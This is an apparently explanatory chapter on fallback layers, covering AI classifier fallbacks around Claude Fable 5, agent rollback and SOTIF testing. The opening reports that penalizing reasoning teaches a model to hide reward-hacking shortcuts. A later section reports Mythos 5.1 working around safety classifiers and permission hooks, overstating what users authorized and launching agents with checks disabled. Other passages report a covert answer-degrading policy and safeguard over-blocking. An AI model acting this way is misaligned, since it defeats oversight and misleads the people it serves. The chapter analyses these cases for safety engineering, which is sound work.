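Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 programming tasks and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then penalizes it during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. If it still takes 100 but mentions only 30, a trigger that fires when the reasoning mentions a shortcut will miss 70 of them, up from 10.

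A designer who wants to rely on such a trigger should therefore keep its activations out of the reward. Even without an explicit penalty, a trigger that is active during training affects the reward, because the model usually earns less when an attempt is blocked than it would have by succeeding. Training therefore still favors reasoning that doesn't set off the trigger. Neural Simplex would be an especially poor match because it retrains the policy to make activations rarer.

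It is then safer to add the fallback after training, though this is often the weakest option for a drone. The main drawback matters less if the fallback ends the task, because the model doesn't have to resume from an unfamiliar state. During training, designers can still discourage shortcuts by checking the finished work, for example by running hidden tests on a program. This puts less direct pressure on the model's reasoning, though the model could still learn to hide a shortcut that the tests miss.

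They also need a way to count shortcuts that doesn't depend on the model mentioning them. Otherwise, the drop from 90 openly discussed shortcuts to 30 would look like an improvement.

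## Fallbacks for language models and software agents

Engineers can describe and test the physical state of a car that has stopped on the shoulder, but a chatbot has no such state to fall back to. When a request triggers the fallback, the system still has to respond, and its response may leave the user worse off.

For a language model, the closest thing to braking is a *refusal*, a short message in place of an answer. It is easy to predict and gives an attacker nothing useful. But if a parent asks how much of a cleaning product would poison a toddler, and this sets off a trigger for questions about poisons, the refusal delays the parent in an emergency.

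A *limited answer* leaves out the dangerous part. For example, a model might explain how to repair a software flaw without writing code that exploits it. This serves many users well, but a reader can mistake a partial answer for a complete one. An incomplete list of drug interactions may leave a nurse worse off than having no list and looking the interactions up.

The system can also pass the request to a *weaker model*, which can answer most ordinary questions and is less useful to an attacker. A fixed rule triggers the switch, but the weaker model is itself a learned policy, so its answer is not hard-coded. It can make mistakes that the stronger model would have avoided, and it may still give an attacker some help.

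Developers can choose between refusing flagged requests and sending them to a weaker model by comparing the help lost with the harm prevented. Suppose, as an invented example, that 990 of 1,000 flagged requests are harmless and 10 are harmful. Refusing a harmless request loses 1 unit of help, and sending it to the weaker model loses 0.2. Refusing a harmful request prevents all of its harm, and the weaker model prevents 70%. If H is the harm from fully answering one harmful request, refusing all 1,000 loses 990 × 0.8 = 792 more units of help than using the weaker model and prevents 3H more harm. Refusal is better only if H exceeds 264. A developer might therefore refuse requests that could contribute to a mass-casualty weapon and use a weaker model for the rest.

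### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

The AI company Anthropic chose a weaker model as the main fallback for Claude Fable 5, which it released on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same trained model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and is available only to vetted organizations. Anthropic considered the model good enough at hacking and biology research to give attackers substantial help, so it did not want to release it to everyone without extra protection.

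Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange. If they detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at *distillation* (collecting a model's answers to train a competing one), Claude Opus 4.8 answers in Fable's place. Anthropic prefers this to a refusal because Opus 4.8 is also capable, so a user with a harmless question still gets a useful answer.

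The fallback depends on how the user reaches the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the web, desktop and mobile apps automatically switch to another model and tell the user which one. In the API, which other companies' software uses to call the model, the default is to block and give a reason. Developers who want a fallback there have to write their own or turn on Anthropic's.

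Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. This average can hide a much larger effect on long tasks. Suppose a typical session has 20 requests and exactly 5% of such sessions involve a fallback. A software agent that makes 500 requests in one run does the work of 25 typical sessions. If flags are independent, the chance that it meets at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁵ ≈ 72%.

Real flags cluster by subject, so a novelist may never see one while a security engineer sees several a day.

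### A margin set wide on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful. The classifiers should block harmful requests, such as one for a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as a search for vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders make. The classifiers also flag some probably benign requests as a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch and expected many of the flags to be needless.

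A wide margin catches more harmful requests and gives some protection against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get past a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks unlock only a narrow kind of answer. If one gets a user slightly past the classifier's boundary, the answers there are still mostly harmless. The altitude buffer in the F-16's ground collision system works similarly, because a small error uses up some of the buffer before the aircraft reaches the ground.

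A needless switch to Opus 4.8 harms the user less than a needless refusal. Under the threshold rule for triggers, less harmful false activations permit a lower threshold, so using Opus 4.8 as the fallback makes a wide margin easier to justify.

Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, acknowledged on launch day that some benign requests would be blocked at first. She said the company wanted to release the model safely as soon as it could and improve the safeguards afterwards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic later estimated that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

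Critics thought the margin was too wide, especially in biology. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad, though he considered Fable the best model available. Even the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

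### Hidden degradation and the apology

Anthropic initially handled one more category of requests without telling users. When Fable 5 detected requests for help developing the most advanced language models, such as work on the infrastructure for training large models, it kept answering but gave weaker answers. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers' work on such models because those developers might not match its own safeguards.

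*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) preserves the original wording from the system card. Anthropic listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding *steering vectors* (numerical patterns that push a model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or lightly retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

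The effect was probably large for the people it reached, even though it touched only 0.03% of traffic. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organizations, and they used the model as much as the average customer, about 30% of their requests would have received weakened answers. AI developers probably use the model more than average, which would make the affected share smaller, but it could still have been a substantial part of their work.

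The policy lasted about a day. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes objections that began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said it was "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in such an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior.

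Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained instead that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, so the technology would advance anyway and power would become more concentrated. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, argued that the limits would also slow medical research that depends on AI.

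Anthropic apologized on 10 June for making "the wrong tradeoff". It announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology, and that the API would return a reason. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it had hidden the measures because users can probe a visible safeguard, so making it robust takes time. It said that hiding the safeguard allowed narrower targeting, which let it release the model quickly with very few false positives.

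The engineering argument for hiding a fallback is serious, because an attacker who sees every flag gets feedback on every attempt. But a visible fallback also gives honest users information they need. A programmer who sees the switch can use another tool or check the answer more carefully, instead of unknowingly building on weakened code, perhaps for weeks. Secrecy also casts doubt on good answers, since anyone working near the restricted subject has to wonder whether an ordinary mistake was deliberate.

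Making the fallback visible dealt with Lambert's and Ball's complaints about secrecy. Howard's complaint still stood because the restriction on other developers remained. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

### What evaluators measured

Independent evaluators also had trouble with the fallback because they could not always tell which model they were testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, collected results from tests they ran before Anthropic temporarily withdrew the model on 12 June.

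Vals AI, a company that tests models on practical tasks, scored Fable 5 in two ways, first including the answers from Opus 4.8 and then counting every refusal as a failure. The overall index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5's rank fell from 2nd to 94th.

The difference shows roughly how often the classifiers fired. It arises because Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable's safeguards had blocked them. The classifiers probably blocked slightly more than that, since Opus 4.8 likely got some of the blocked questions wrong. Almost all of these blocks would count as false activations, because a correct answer to an exam question rarely helps anyone build a weapon.

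The 93% score reflects what a user of the Claude app experiences, while the 56% score reflects what a developer gets from the API without turning on a fallback. Neither score measures what the underlying model could do on its own, which evaluators could not test because Mythos 5 was not publicly available.

Other evaluators reported fallback rates above Anthropic's 5% average. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, mostly science questions. Fable 5 still ranked first on the index with a score of 64.9, ahead of Opus 4.8. A chart in the article shows a 100% fallback rate on ProgramBench, a programming benchmark. These rates are not directly comparable with Anthropic's, which covers ordinary sessions rather than difficult test questions.

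Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The table shows the pass rates.

| Tasks included | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only tasks that Fable 5 completed itself | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Only tasks that Fable 5 passed to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | – | – |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | – |

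The gap between 22.8% and 17.6% does not isolate the fallback's effect, because the two groups contain different tasks. The tasks passed to the fallback might have been harder for Fable 5 too. A fair test would run the same tasks with the classifiers on and off, which only Anthropic and its partners could do.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to take part for another reason. Anthropic keeps all prompts and answers for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests and to find false positives, and the foundation did not want to hand over its secret questions on those terms. Keeping this data provides better evidence for tuning the trigger, but it also prevented some independent testing.

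The article also points out that any score measured with the classifiers on can become outdated, since Anthropic can retune them at any time and did so within weeks.

### Tighter in July, looser in August

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards. The researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write demonstration code for one of them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier.

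According to Anthropic, this classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Blocking these particular requests probably didn't prevent much harm. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8, which could do the same work unless its own safeguards stop it. A weaker model is a useful fallback only for tasks it does less well. Anthropic's better argument is that the Amazon technique had reached only the safety margin, and that restoring the margin keeps later techniques further from dangerous answers.

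Many users thought the model itself had become worse. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recalls that an outside benchmarking company needed only a day to find that the weights had not changed and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded each switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer, which did little to make the fallback visible because users had to search for the notice.

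Anthropic's next change reduced fallbacks. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that a new classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions because useful and harmful research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier can't easily distinguish drug research from harmful research when a request mentions only the toxin.

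To narrow what triggers the fallback, the team rewrote the classifier's *constitution*, the written rules for what to allow and block. The new version describes harmless uses in much more detail. After consulting experts, the team produced new training data from these rules and retrained the classifier. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now usually stay with Fable. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, now to the newer Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

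An 85% reduction can come from a better detector, a looser threshold or both. Anthropic describes the new classifier as better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, and says it checked that the classifier still "generally" triggers on dangerous content. But it doesn't give the share of dangerous requests missed before and after the change. Without those numbers, an outsider can't work out how much of the improvement came from accepting more risk.

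### The 5.1 and 5.2 models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a model released on 1 September, describes the cybersecurity trigger in more detail. A *probe*, a test that measures the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. Anything that looks related to cybersecurity goes to a separate language model, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the exchange. This keeps costs down because the second model processes only a fraction of the traffic. But it never receives requests that the probe misses, so the probe has to flag borderline requests too.

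Fable 5.1 also has a more useful rule, under which it is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Defenders usually have their own source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule will block some legitimate researchers, but it separates defenders from attackers better than a ban on all work on vulnerabilities would.

In the system card, Anthropic reports both a wider safety margin and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both claims can be true because Anthropic defines false positives there as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes harmless requests inside the deliberate margin. Anthropic did count such requests as false positives in its August post on biology, so anyone comparing the company's figures over time needs to check which definition applies. The choice of definition doesn't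 change how much help users lose when their harmless requests fall within the margin.

Users probably did see fewer interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. It also includes one reason Anthropic had to act. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

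The safeguards still measurably reduced performance. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same weights, so a difference between their scores mostly reflects their safeguards. As paddo points out, Anthropic published a 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and attributed it to cybersecurity safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic also tested the safety of the fallback models by running about 720 simulated investigations with the classifiers and fallbacks switched on. Behavior was slightly worse on several measures than without them. When Fable 5.1 handed over to a less well-aligned model, that model more often did things it shouldn't. Anthropic argues that this matters less because the weaker model can also give less help to someone with bad intentions. That argument is reasonable for bioweapons, where expertise is the main danger, but less reassuring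 for an agent with access to a company's files, because even a weak model can delete the wrong folder.

A fallback model needs its own protection if attackers can deliberately trigger the switch to it. According to paddo, every successful break in Anthropic's attack tests of Fable 5.1 took place on a fallback model.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026) and uses different fallbacks for different hazards. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, states that most apps send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. This split makes sense because Opus 5's own cybersecurity safeguards fall back to Opus 4.8. API customers still have to configure the fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards through verification programs.

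On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This 0.7-point difference is much smaller than the 5.1-point gap, but the tests differ, so the comparison does not show that the safeguards now reduce performance less. In cybersecurity, a false activation may even reduce performance more than before, because Opus 4.8 has been the fallback since June while the model it replaces has improved twice.

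### OpenAI's rerouting in February 2026

OpenAI had used a similar fallback four months before Fable 5. In February 2026, it began sending requests to the less capable GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.3-Codex, its programming model, when its systems flagged them as a cybersecurity risk. The company also acknowledged that a fault had misrouted some requests to GPT-5.2.

A routing fault can lie in the classifier or in the switching logic behind it. Users can't tell which, because the answers get worse either way. Each answer should therefore be labeled with the model that wrote it and the reason for any switch. Engineers can then compare the classifier's decisions with the actual routing. An unflagged request that went to GPT-5.2 suggests a fault in the switching logic, while a sudden rise in flags on ordinary programming requests suggests one in the classifier.

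### Agents that act in steps

A chatbot's fallback only has to replace text. A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by running commands, editing files or sending emails. It may take hundreds of steps, each of which can change something outside the conversation. A fallback layer can check each tool call before it runs.

| Response | What it requires | How it can cause harm |
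|---|---|---|
| Block one call | A test that can judge the call before it runs | Later steps may depend on the missing one |
| Pause for approval | A person who understands the request and answers in time | Work stays half finished during the wait, and people may approve out of habit |
| Undo earlier steps | A record of the previous state and a way back to it | It can erase other people's work, and it can't recall an email |
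| Stop the agent | Control over every process that the agent has started | The task stays wherever it was |

Human approval works best when the agent rarely asks for it. If an agent asks 200 times in one run and each answer takes 30 seconds, a person spends 100 minutes approving steps, nearly all of them harmless. Like the pilots who learned to ignore ground warnings, the person will probably stop reading the requests. It might be better for the agent to ask once about the overall plan and again before any step it can't reverse.

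The trigger may also fire for reasons unrelated to the agent's task. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the checks on Opus 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and data from connected tools, any of which can set off a fallback. An agent doing routine maintenance could therefore trigger a fallback by opening an old security report.

### Stopping halfway through a database migration

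Suppose an online shop asks an agent to move one million customer records from an old database table to a new one. The agent copies the records in batches of 10,000, deleting each batch from the old table after copying it. After batch 60 of 100, it reads a log file that mentions a past break-in. A classifier flags the request, and because the developer never configured a fallback, the API returns a refusal and the agent stops.

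The new table now contains 600,000 customers, and the old one contains 400,000. The shop's current software can't find the customers in the new table, and the updated software won't find those in the old one. Every customer could log in before the migration and could have logged in once it was complete, but the fallback left the database in a state that locks some of them out.

Restoring a backup would bring back all the customers, but it might also erase any changes made since. If the shop takes 40 orders a minute and the backup is 25 minutes old, the shop would lose 1,000 orders. Passing the job to a weaker model might work, but that model would have to infer from the record which batches had moved. If it restarted from the beginning and treated an empty batch as an error, it could make the damage worse.

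The shop can avoid most of this by changing the order of the steps. The agent copies all the records without deleting any, while the shop's software saves new changes to both tables. The agent then checks that the tables match, switches the software to the new table, and keeps the old one for a week.

| The agent stops after | Condition of the shop | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the new table | Works as before | Delete the empty table |
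| Copying 60 of 100 batches | Works as before, using the old table | Resume, or delete the new table |
| Switching the software over | Works, using the new table | Switch back, since both tables are current |
| Deleting the old table | Works, using the new table | Restore a backup |

The fallback in every row leaves the shop in working order. This applies the Simplex idea to software. Before each step, the layer checks that the fallback could handle the resulting state. Only the deletion is hard to undo, so the layer should request approval before allowing it.

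A database *transaction* groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the agent stops partway through, the database discards the unfinished changes. But a transaction covering a million records can lock the table and keep customers from saving anything, and the lock would last longer if the agent paused for approval. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed splitting long transactions into short ones, each with a prepared *compensating* transaction that reverses its effect.

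Neither method covers effects outside the database. If the agent has already emailed 600,000 customers about their new accounts, the best available compensation is a second email, so steps like this should come last.

An agent can stop halfway through some jobs without doing damage. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 had completed a migration across 50 million lines of code in a day. If engineers keep such edits in a separate copy of the code until they have tested them, an agent that stops halfway doesn't affect customers. Changes to a live database can affect customers immediately unless engineers build a similar separation.

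How quickly the agent should stop also depends on why the trigger fired. If the log file caused a false alarm, the agent should finish its current batch and halt at the next stable point. If the agent is copying customer records to an unknown server, the layer should cut it off immediately, even if that means some customers can't log in for an hour. To support this choice, the trigger needs to return a category and a level of urgency along with "blocked".

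### Written rules for agents

Many of these rules are simple enough to write down. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing them. Each rule has three parts: an event that prompts a check, one or more conditions to test, and a response if the conditions hold. The response can be to ask the user, have the model reconsider its action, carry out a prepared action or stop the agent.

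For the online shop, a rule of this kind could be:

- **Event:** the agent is about to run a database command.
- **Conditions:** the command deletes a table, and the latest backup is more than an hour old.
- **Response:** ask the user.

AgentSpec uses "trigger" for the event alone, whereas a fallback layer's trigger also includes the conditions. The rule runs outside the model, so the model's justification for the deletion doesn't change the result.

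In tests by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, such rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by agents that write and run code, eliminated all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, and made self-driving cars comply with every traffic law tested. The checks took milliseconds, a negligible delay when a language model may need seconds to choose an action.

These results show that the rules work in situations that somebody anticipated. To test whether a model could anticipate such situations, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 write the rules. About 96% of the household robot actions that its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only about 71% of the hazards. Its rules also identified 87% of risky code and kept the cars from breaking the law in five of eight scenarios. A fixed rule does nothing in a situation that its author left out, which is also why Waymo's cars drove into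 closed lanes.

Written rules and learned classifiers can cover some of each other's gaps. A rule can reliably block any deletion that lacks a backup, but it can't easily detect that a series of ordinary commands adds up to theft. A classifier may detect the pattern, but it will also miss some thefts and flag some harmless activity. It makes sense to require both checks to pass for actions that can't be undone.

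### When the check fails or the agent goes around it

A check can also return no result, for example because a classifier takes too long or a script crashes. A layer that *fails closed* then blocks the call, while one that *fails open* lets it through.

Failing closed can interrupt a lot of work. If a check fails once in 1,000 calls and an agent makes 1,000 calls per run, about 63% of runs will have at least one failure. Retrying once would reduce this to about 0.1% if the failures were independent. But outages can last for minutes, so the agent also needs a stable point where it can wait.

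The right default depends on the action. A command that deletes customer records should fail closed, because a delay does little harm and a mistake may be permanent. An alert from an agent that monitors a hospital's oxygen supply should fail open, because blocking it could do far more harm than sending it needlessly.

Failing closed also works only if the agent accepts the block. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that when its models took unintended actions on real websites, they mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The system card for Fable 5.1 reports that inside the company, Mythos 5.1 in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or broken *permission hooks*, the scripts that approve or reject an agent's actions. It sometimes did this by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched other agents with their permission checks disabled.

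Anthropic found these cases in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue a goal of its own. At a million outputs a day, that rate would still allow up to 100 cases daily, and it excludes any that the monitoring missed. The broken hooks are especially relevant to fallback design because a hook that fails closed by accident blocks legitimate work, which can lead a model trained to finish tasks to look for another route.

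The block therefore has to hold even if the agent tries another way to take the blocked action. In the shop, the agent could use a database account that has no permission to delete tables, and so could any agent it launches. The database would then enforce the limit, and a rule in the agent's own software would be a convenience that catches most mistakes early. The layer should treat any attempt to get around a block as a new trigger and halt the run at the next stable point, even if the original block was a false alarm.

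## Testing the fallback before and after release

A fallback layer acts rarely, so engineers learn little about its performance from ordinary driving. They have to find situations where it might fail, stage them, and work out how much testing it would take to expose a rare error.

### The SOTIF procedure

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, organizes this work around scenarios. According to Ansys' *What is SOTIF*, each scenario is either safe or unsafe, and either known or unknown to the developer. The main goal is to discover the unknown unsafe ones so that engineers can deal with them. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe the standard's full procedure, which has roughly five steps:

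1. List the hazardous things the vehicle could do, such as braking for no reason.
2. Set an *acceptance criterion*, which limits the risk that may remain.
3. Look for weaknesses in the design and for the *triggering conditions* that expose them. Change the design if the risk is too high.
4. Test the known unsafe scenarios, then search for unknown ones, for example with long road drives.
5. Release the system if the results meet the criterion, and watch for new triggering conditions in service.

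A triggering condition differs from a fallback layer's trigger. Both appear in an example from ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the forerunner of the current standard, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The triggering condition is the encounter with the sign, and the trigger is the test that wrongly detected a vehicle.

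In *PlusAI Safety Analysis Framework (SAF)*, Lathi and Dingli divide a similar failure into parts engineers can test. A self-driving truck brakes hard for an empty plastic bag. The flaw is that its perception software can't tell whether wind-blown debris is dangerous. The triggering condition is the bag crossing the lane, and the scenario is highway driving with a car close behind. This gives engineers a specific requirement, to distinguish light debris from solid obstacles, rather than a general one to prevent unintended braking. The test also needs the car behind, because it makes the needless stop dangerous.

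### Five things to measure separately

The table gives invented crash counts per 100 million km for two versions of a fallback layer.

| Cause of the crash | Version A | Version B | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed activation | 6 | 1 | Share of real hazards for which the fallback stays idle |
| False activation | 1 | 6 | Needless activations per 100,000 km |
| Maneuver fails once begun | 4 | 1 | Share of justified activations that don't reach the intended state |
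| Maneuver itself does harm | 0 | 1 | Injuries and near misses per justified activation |
| Trouble after handback | 1 | 3 | Crashes and repeat activations in the next minute |
| Total | 12 | 12 | |

Both versions have the same crash rate, but they need different fixes. Version A misses hazards and often fails to complete the maneuver, while version B brakes needlessly and may return control too early.

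An overall crash rate mixes the fallback's performance with the policy's. If a new policy makes half as many mistakes, crashes may fall even though the fallback has become worse. Engineers can separate the two effects by running the same test with the fallback on and off, as Vitelli and colleagues did for SafetyNet and as Vals AI partly did for Fable 5.

A system with two fallback layers needs more test runs. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a simulated parking scene with several pedestrians. The researchers ran it for 20 seconds with only a shield, with only an emergency brake, and with both. In one illustrated case, the shield acted earlier than the brake and slowed the car more gently. The brake took priority whenever both were triggered, so the run with both could also show whether the brake cut off the shield's gentler response.

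### From an acceptable risk to a test

Engineers have to translate an acceptance criterion into a *validation target*, a test result that would show the system meets the criterion. In the standard's example for emergency braking, as Betschinske and colleagues explain it, false activations must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause.

This is stricter than it needs to be, because most needless braking doesn't lead to a collision. Betschinske and colleagues describe a correction:

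R = A / (P_E · P_C · P_S),

where R is the acceptable rate of false activations and A is the acceptable rate of harm. P_E is the chance that a false activation happens in dangerous circumstances, such as with a car close behind. P_C is the chance that nobody can then prevent a collision, and P_S is the chance that the collision is severe enough to count.

Suppose a designer accepts one such collision per 20 million km and counts every collision. If a car is close behind in one of every 10 false activations, and its driver fails to stop in time in one of every 20 of those cases, then one false activation in 200 causes a collision. The limit is therefore one false activation per 100,000 km. If the company launches in a city where close following is twice as common, the limit should be one per 200,000 km.

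A single limit can also be wrong for some conditions. *When and How Severely* (2026) found that one overall limit on sensor noise was too strict for four of six driving scenarios. It proposes a separate limit for each, along with a limit on how often severe errors occur. A limit that is too lenient for some conditions is more dangerous. For example, a detector that meets its target in clear weather may not meet it in fog. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that none of the earlier work it reviews examined whether a target met in one condition is also met in another.

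### How much driving shows that an error is rare

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a false activation. If the true probability is p per trial, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If each kilometre counts as a trial, showing that false activations occur less than once per 100,000 km takes about 300,000 km without one.

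A good system can easily fail this test. If its true rate is one false activation per 200,000 km, it is twice as good as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of driving 300,000 km without one. A longer test can allow a few false activations.

| False activations allowed | Distance needed | Chance that a system twice as good as the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 km | 22% |
| 1 | 474,000 km | 31% |
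| 2 | 630,000 km | 39% |
| 5 | 1,051,000 km | 57% |

Engineers have to choose a row before they start testing. Betschinske and colleagues point out that a team can't extend a failed test of this kind, because that would raise the chance of passing a bad system. It has to start a new test, and if the failure was serious enough, it has to modify the system first. Repeating the test without changes is also misleading. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten.

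The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble later use. For example, driving past the same billboard 1,000 times does not show that a car can handle 1,000 different billboards.

### Why road tests can't settle the rate of fatal crashes

The same arithmetic gives impractical test distances for deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 deaths would occur, and the same fleet would need 400 years.

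Fleets are now much larger, and Waymo has passed 200 million driverless miles. But a company can't collect most of those miles before release, and after each software update it's unclear how many of the old miles still count. Injuries are easier to study. At the US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the minimum test distance is about 3.9 million miles without an injury.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock treat the car as if its mileage were the only thing known about it. The researcher argues that nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. This objection is fair for a fallback layer that has been proved to work as specified. But the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard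 to prove, and the final confidence depends heavily on the initial confidence.

Engineers can reduce the distance by splitting a rare failure into two more common parts:

rate of missed hazards = rate of hazards × share of hazards missed.

Suppose a hazard occurs once per million km and the designer accepts one missed hazard per 100 million km. The trigger may then miss at most 1% of hazards, and 300 staged hazards without a miss would show this with 95% confidence. Testing the rate of missed hazards per km directly would take 300 million km of driving without a miss. If the hazard rate is itself an estimate, the hazard rate and the trigger's miss rate each need 97.5% confidence to give 95% overall, which raises the number of staged hazards to about 370.

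*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) describes how testers staged hazards for Tesla's Full Self-Driving at the Mcity test track. Robotic platforms, low enough for a car to drive over, stood in for other vehicles and pedestrians. The Tesla reacted properly to a jaywalking pedestrian. The testers attached only a GPS device to the car, so an outside organization could test other cars in the same way. However, this method can't show whether the planner or a fallback made the car brake. Repeating the test 300 times with the same dummy on the same track would also be weak evidence of how the car would react to 300 different pedestrians.

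### Fault injection and simulation

In *fault injection*, engineers introduce an error to see whether the fallback detects it and recovers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines each fault by its type, starting condition, duration, severity and expected hazard. The faults are bad high-level commands, such as skipping a checkpoint or crossing a restricted area. The simulator introduces them near decision points and boundaries to test whether the monitor reacts while recovery is still possible. The evaluation covers detection, wrongly rejected commands and failed recoveries.

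Engineers should inject the cause of a failure as well as its effect. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include a broken angle-of-attack vane, so they also left out the extra alarms it would have triggered. A person can also cause the fault. *Simulation-Based Application of Safety of The Intended Functionality to Mitigate Foreseeable Misuse* (2025) simulates a driver who ignores a request to take over, to test whether the car then reduces its functions or begins a minimal risk maneuver.

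*FaultGene* (2026) uses a language model to write fault tests for *hardware-in-the-loop* rigs, which connect real onboard hardware to a simulated road. This cut preparation time from an estimated 12 hours per fault type to 10 minutes. Running the tests for 20 fault types still took 200 hours, so the total time fell only from 440 hours to 203.

Fault injection covers only errors that a person has thought of or a model has generated. It does not show how often those errors occur, and a dead sensor is easier to simulate than a detector that gives wrong outputs with high confidence.

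Simulation can help find failures that nobody listed. Foresee, the tool in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely, then slightly changes the scene around them. It found many near misses in apparently uneventful drives, and these changes turned many of them into failures.

A search like this shows that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. To estimate the failure rate, engineers have to correct for the scenes they chose to overrepresent. Suppose night rain makes up 1% of real driving and 50% of the simulations. Each failure in night rain should count as 1/50 of a failure. Betschinske and colleagues note that simulated sensors and surroundings are not yet realistic enough, so even the corrected rate may be wrong.

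### Replay and shadow mode

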